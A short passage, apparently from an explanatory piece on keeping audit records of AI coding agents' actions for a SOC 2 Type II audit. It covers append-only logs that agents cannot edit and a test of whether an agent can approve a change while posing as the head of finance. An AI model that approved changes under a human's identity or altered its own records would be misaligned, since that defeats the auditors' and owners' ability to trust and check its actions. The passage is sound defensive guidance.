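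The record also has to cover the whole audit period, which for a Type II audit is often six months or a year. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, which is why Manji had none from before 14 September. The shop should keep the records in a separate store where agents can add entries about their own actions but cannot edit or delete anything. It can then test the arrangement by asking an agent to approve a harmless change as the head of finance. If the deployment system accepts that approval, an auditor has no reason to trust the other approvals.
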